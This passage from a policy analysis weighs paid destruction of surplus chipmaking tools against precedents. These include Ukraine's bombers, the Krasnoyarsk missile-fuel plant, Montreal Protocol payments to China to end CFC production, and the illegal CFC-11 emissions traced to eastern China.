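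Ukraine's heavy bombers show that resale can compete with destruction. The American programme paid to cut up many of them, but did not pay Ukraine for the aircraft themselves. In 1999 Ukraine agreed to give Russia eleven of the bombers and several hundred cruise missiles in return for the cancellation of $285 million of gas debt. Russia later attacked Ukraine with cruise missiles launched from bombers of the same types. A compensation scheme for scanners would have to at least match the best offer from another buyer, or ban such sales.

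Another project failed because the surplus turned out to have a civilian use. The United States spent about $95 million on a plant near Krasnoyarsk to dispose of liquid fuel from scrapped missiles. In 2002 Russia disclosed that it had used the fuel for space launches instead, which left the plant with no fuel to process. Russia had made no binding promise to deliver it. Anyone who pays for a facility to shred scanners should first get a commitment to deliver specific machines, listed by serial number.

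### Paying factories to stop making CFCs

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1990 its members created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay developing countries' extra costs of complying. The fund has since approved more than $4 billion for projects.

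Some of this money paid factories to close. In 1999 the fund agreed to give China $150 million over about ten years to end CFC production, and India $82 million. It paid in annual instalments, provided independent checks showed that production had stayed below an agreed limit that fell over time. The factories had to dismantle their CFC production lines and destroy the key equipment. China ended its last ordinary CFC production in July 2007, two and a half years early.

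A later agreement more closely resembles the problem of surplus chipmaking tools. In 2013 the fund offered China up to $385 million to phase out production of HCFCs, the less harmful chemicals that had replaced many CFCs, by 2030. China also agreed to retire capacity that was already idle because of the Protocol's limits. The fund was therefore paying partly to retire equipment that its owners could not legally use, presumably because they might otherwise have restarted it.

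Both agreements spread payment over years and tied it to total production as well as to the destruction of particular machines. This gave the Chinese government a reason to watch the whole industry. A fund for scanners could do the same by making each instalment depend on the country's total output of AI chips.

The sums would be much larger for chipmaking equipment, since the $150 million China received for its entire CFC industry would not buy one new EUV scanner. Paying per machine would also encourage owners to buy more machines before the agreement took effect, so the fund should pay only for those the manufacturer had delivered before a fixed date in the past.

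### The CFC-11 that came back

In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that annual global emissions of CFC-11, used mainly to make insulating foam, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 per cent, since 2012. Members of the Montreal Protocol had reported almost no production for years. Old foam and refrigerators still leaked the gas, but those leaks should have been declining, so someone was probably making more.

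A second group, led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol, used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace the source. In 2019 the group reported that emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces, and that this rise accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had found foam manufacturers in several provinces who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

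China increased its inspections and closed some illegal producers. Global emissions fell sharply after 2018 and by 2019 had returned to about their level before the rise. Much about the illegal industry remains unknown, because the amounts Chinese officials reported seizing were far too small to account for the earlier emissions.

Nobody has shown that the factories paid to destroy their equipment had secretly rebuilt it. The Protocol's technical advisers thought the CFC-11 more likely came from small makeshift plants or from larger plants that normally made permitted chemicals. The fund had paid to close the known CFC lines, but the chemistry was simple and the ingredients were still available. Destroying etchers in a country that makes its own carries a similar risk, and a fab with permission to make phone processors could cheat much as a plant making permitted refrigerants could.

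The illegal production also began after China had received the main payments for ending it. A fund for chipmaking tools could hold some money back. It might pay half of the €4.05 billion in the example when inspectors confirmed the destruction and the rest over ten years, about €200 million a year, as long as they found no forbidden production. This would give the government a continuing reason to look for cheats, although €200 million would hardly deter a government set on cheating on a large scale itself.

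CFC-11 escapes into the air and lasts for decades, so scientists could use a station on a Korean island to detect production that China had not reported. Chip inspectors would lack this advantage because a hidden fab releases nothing so distinctive.
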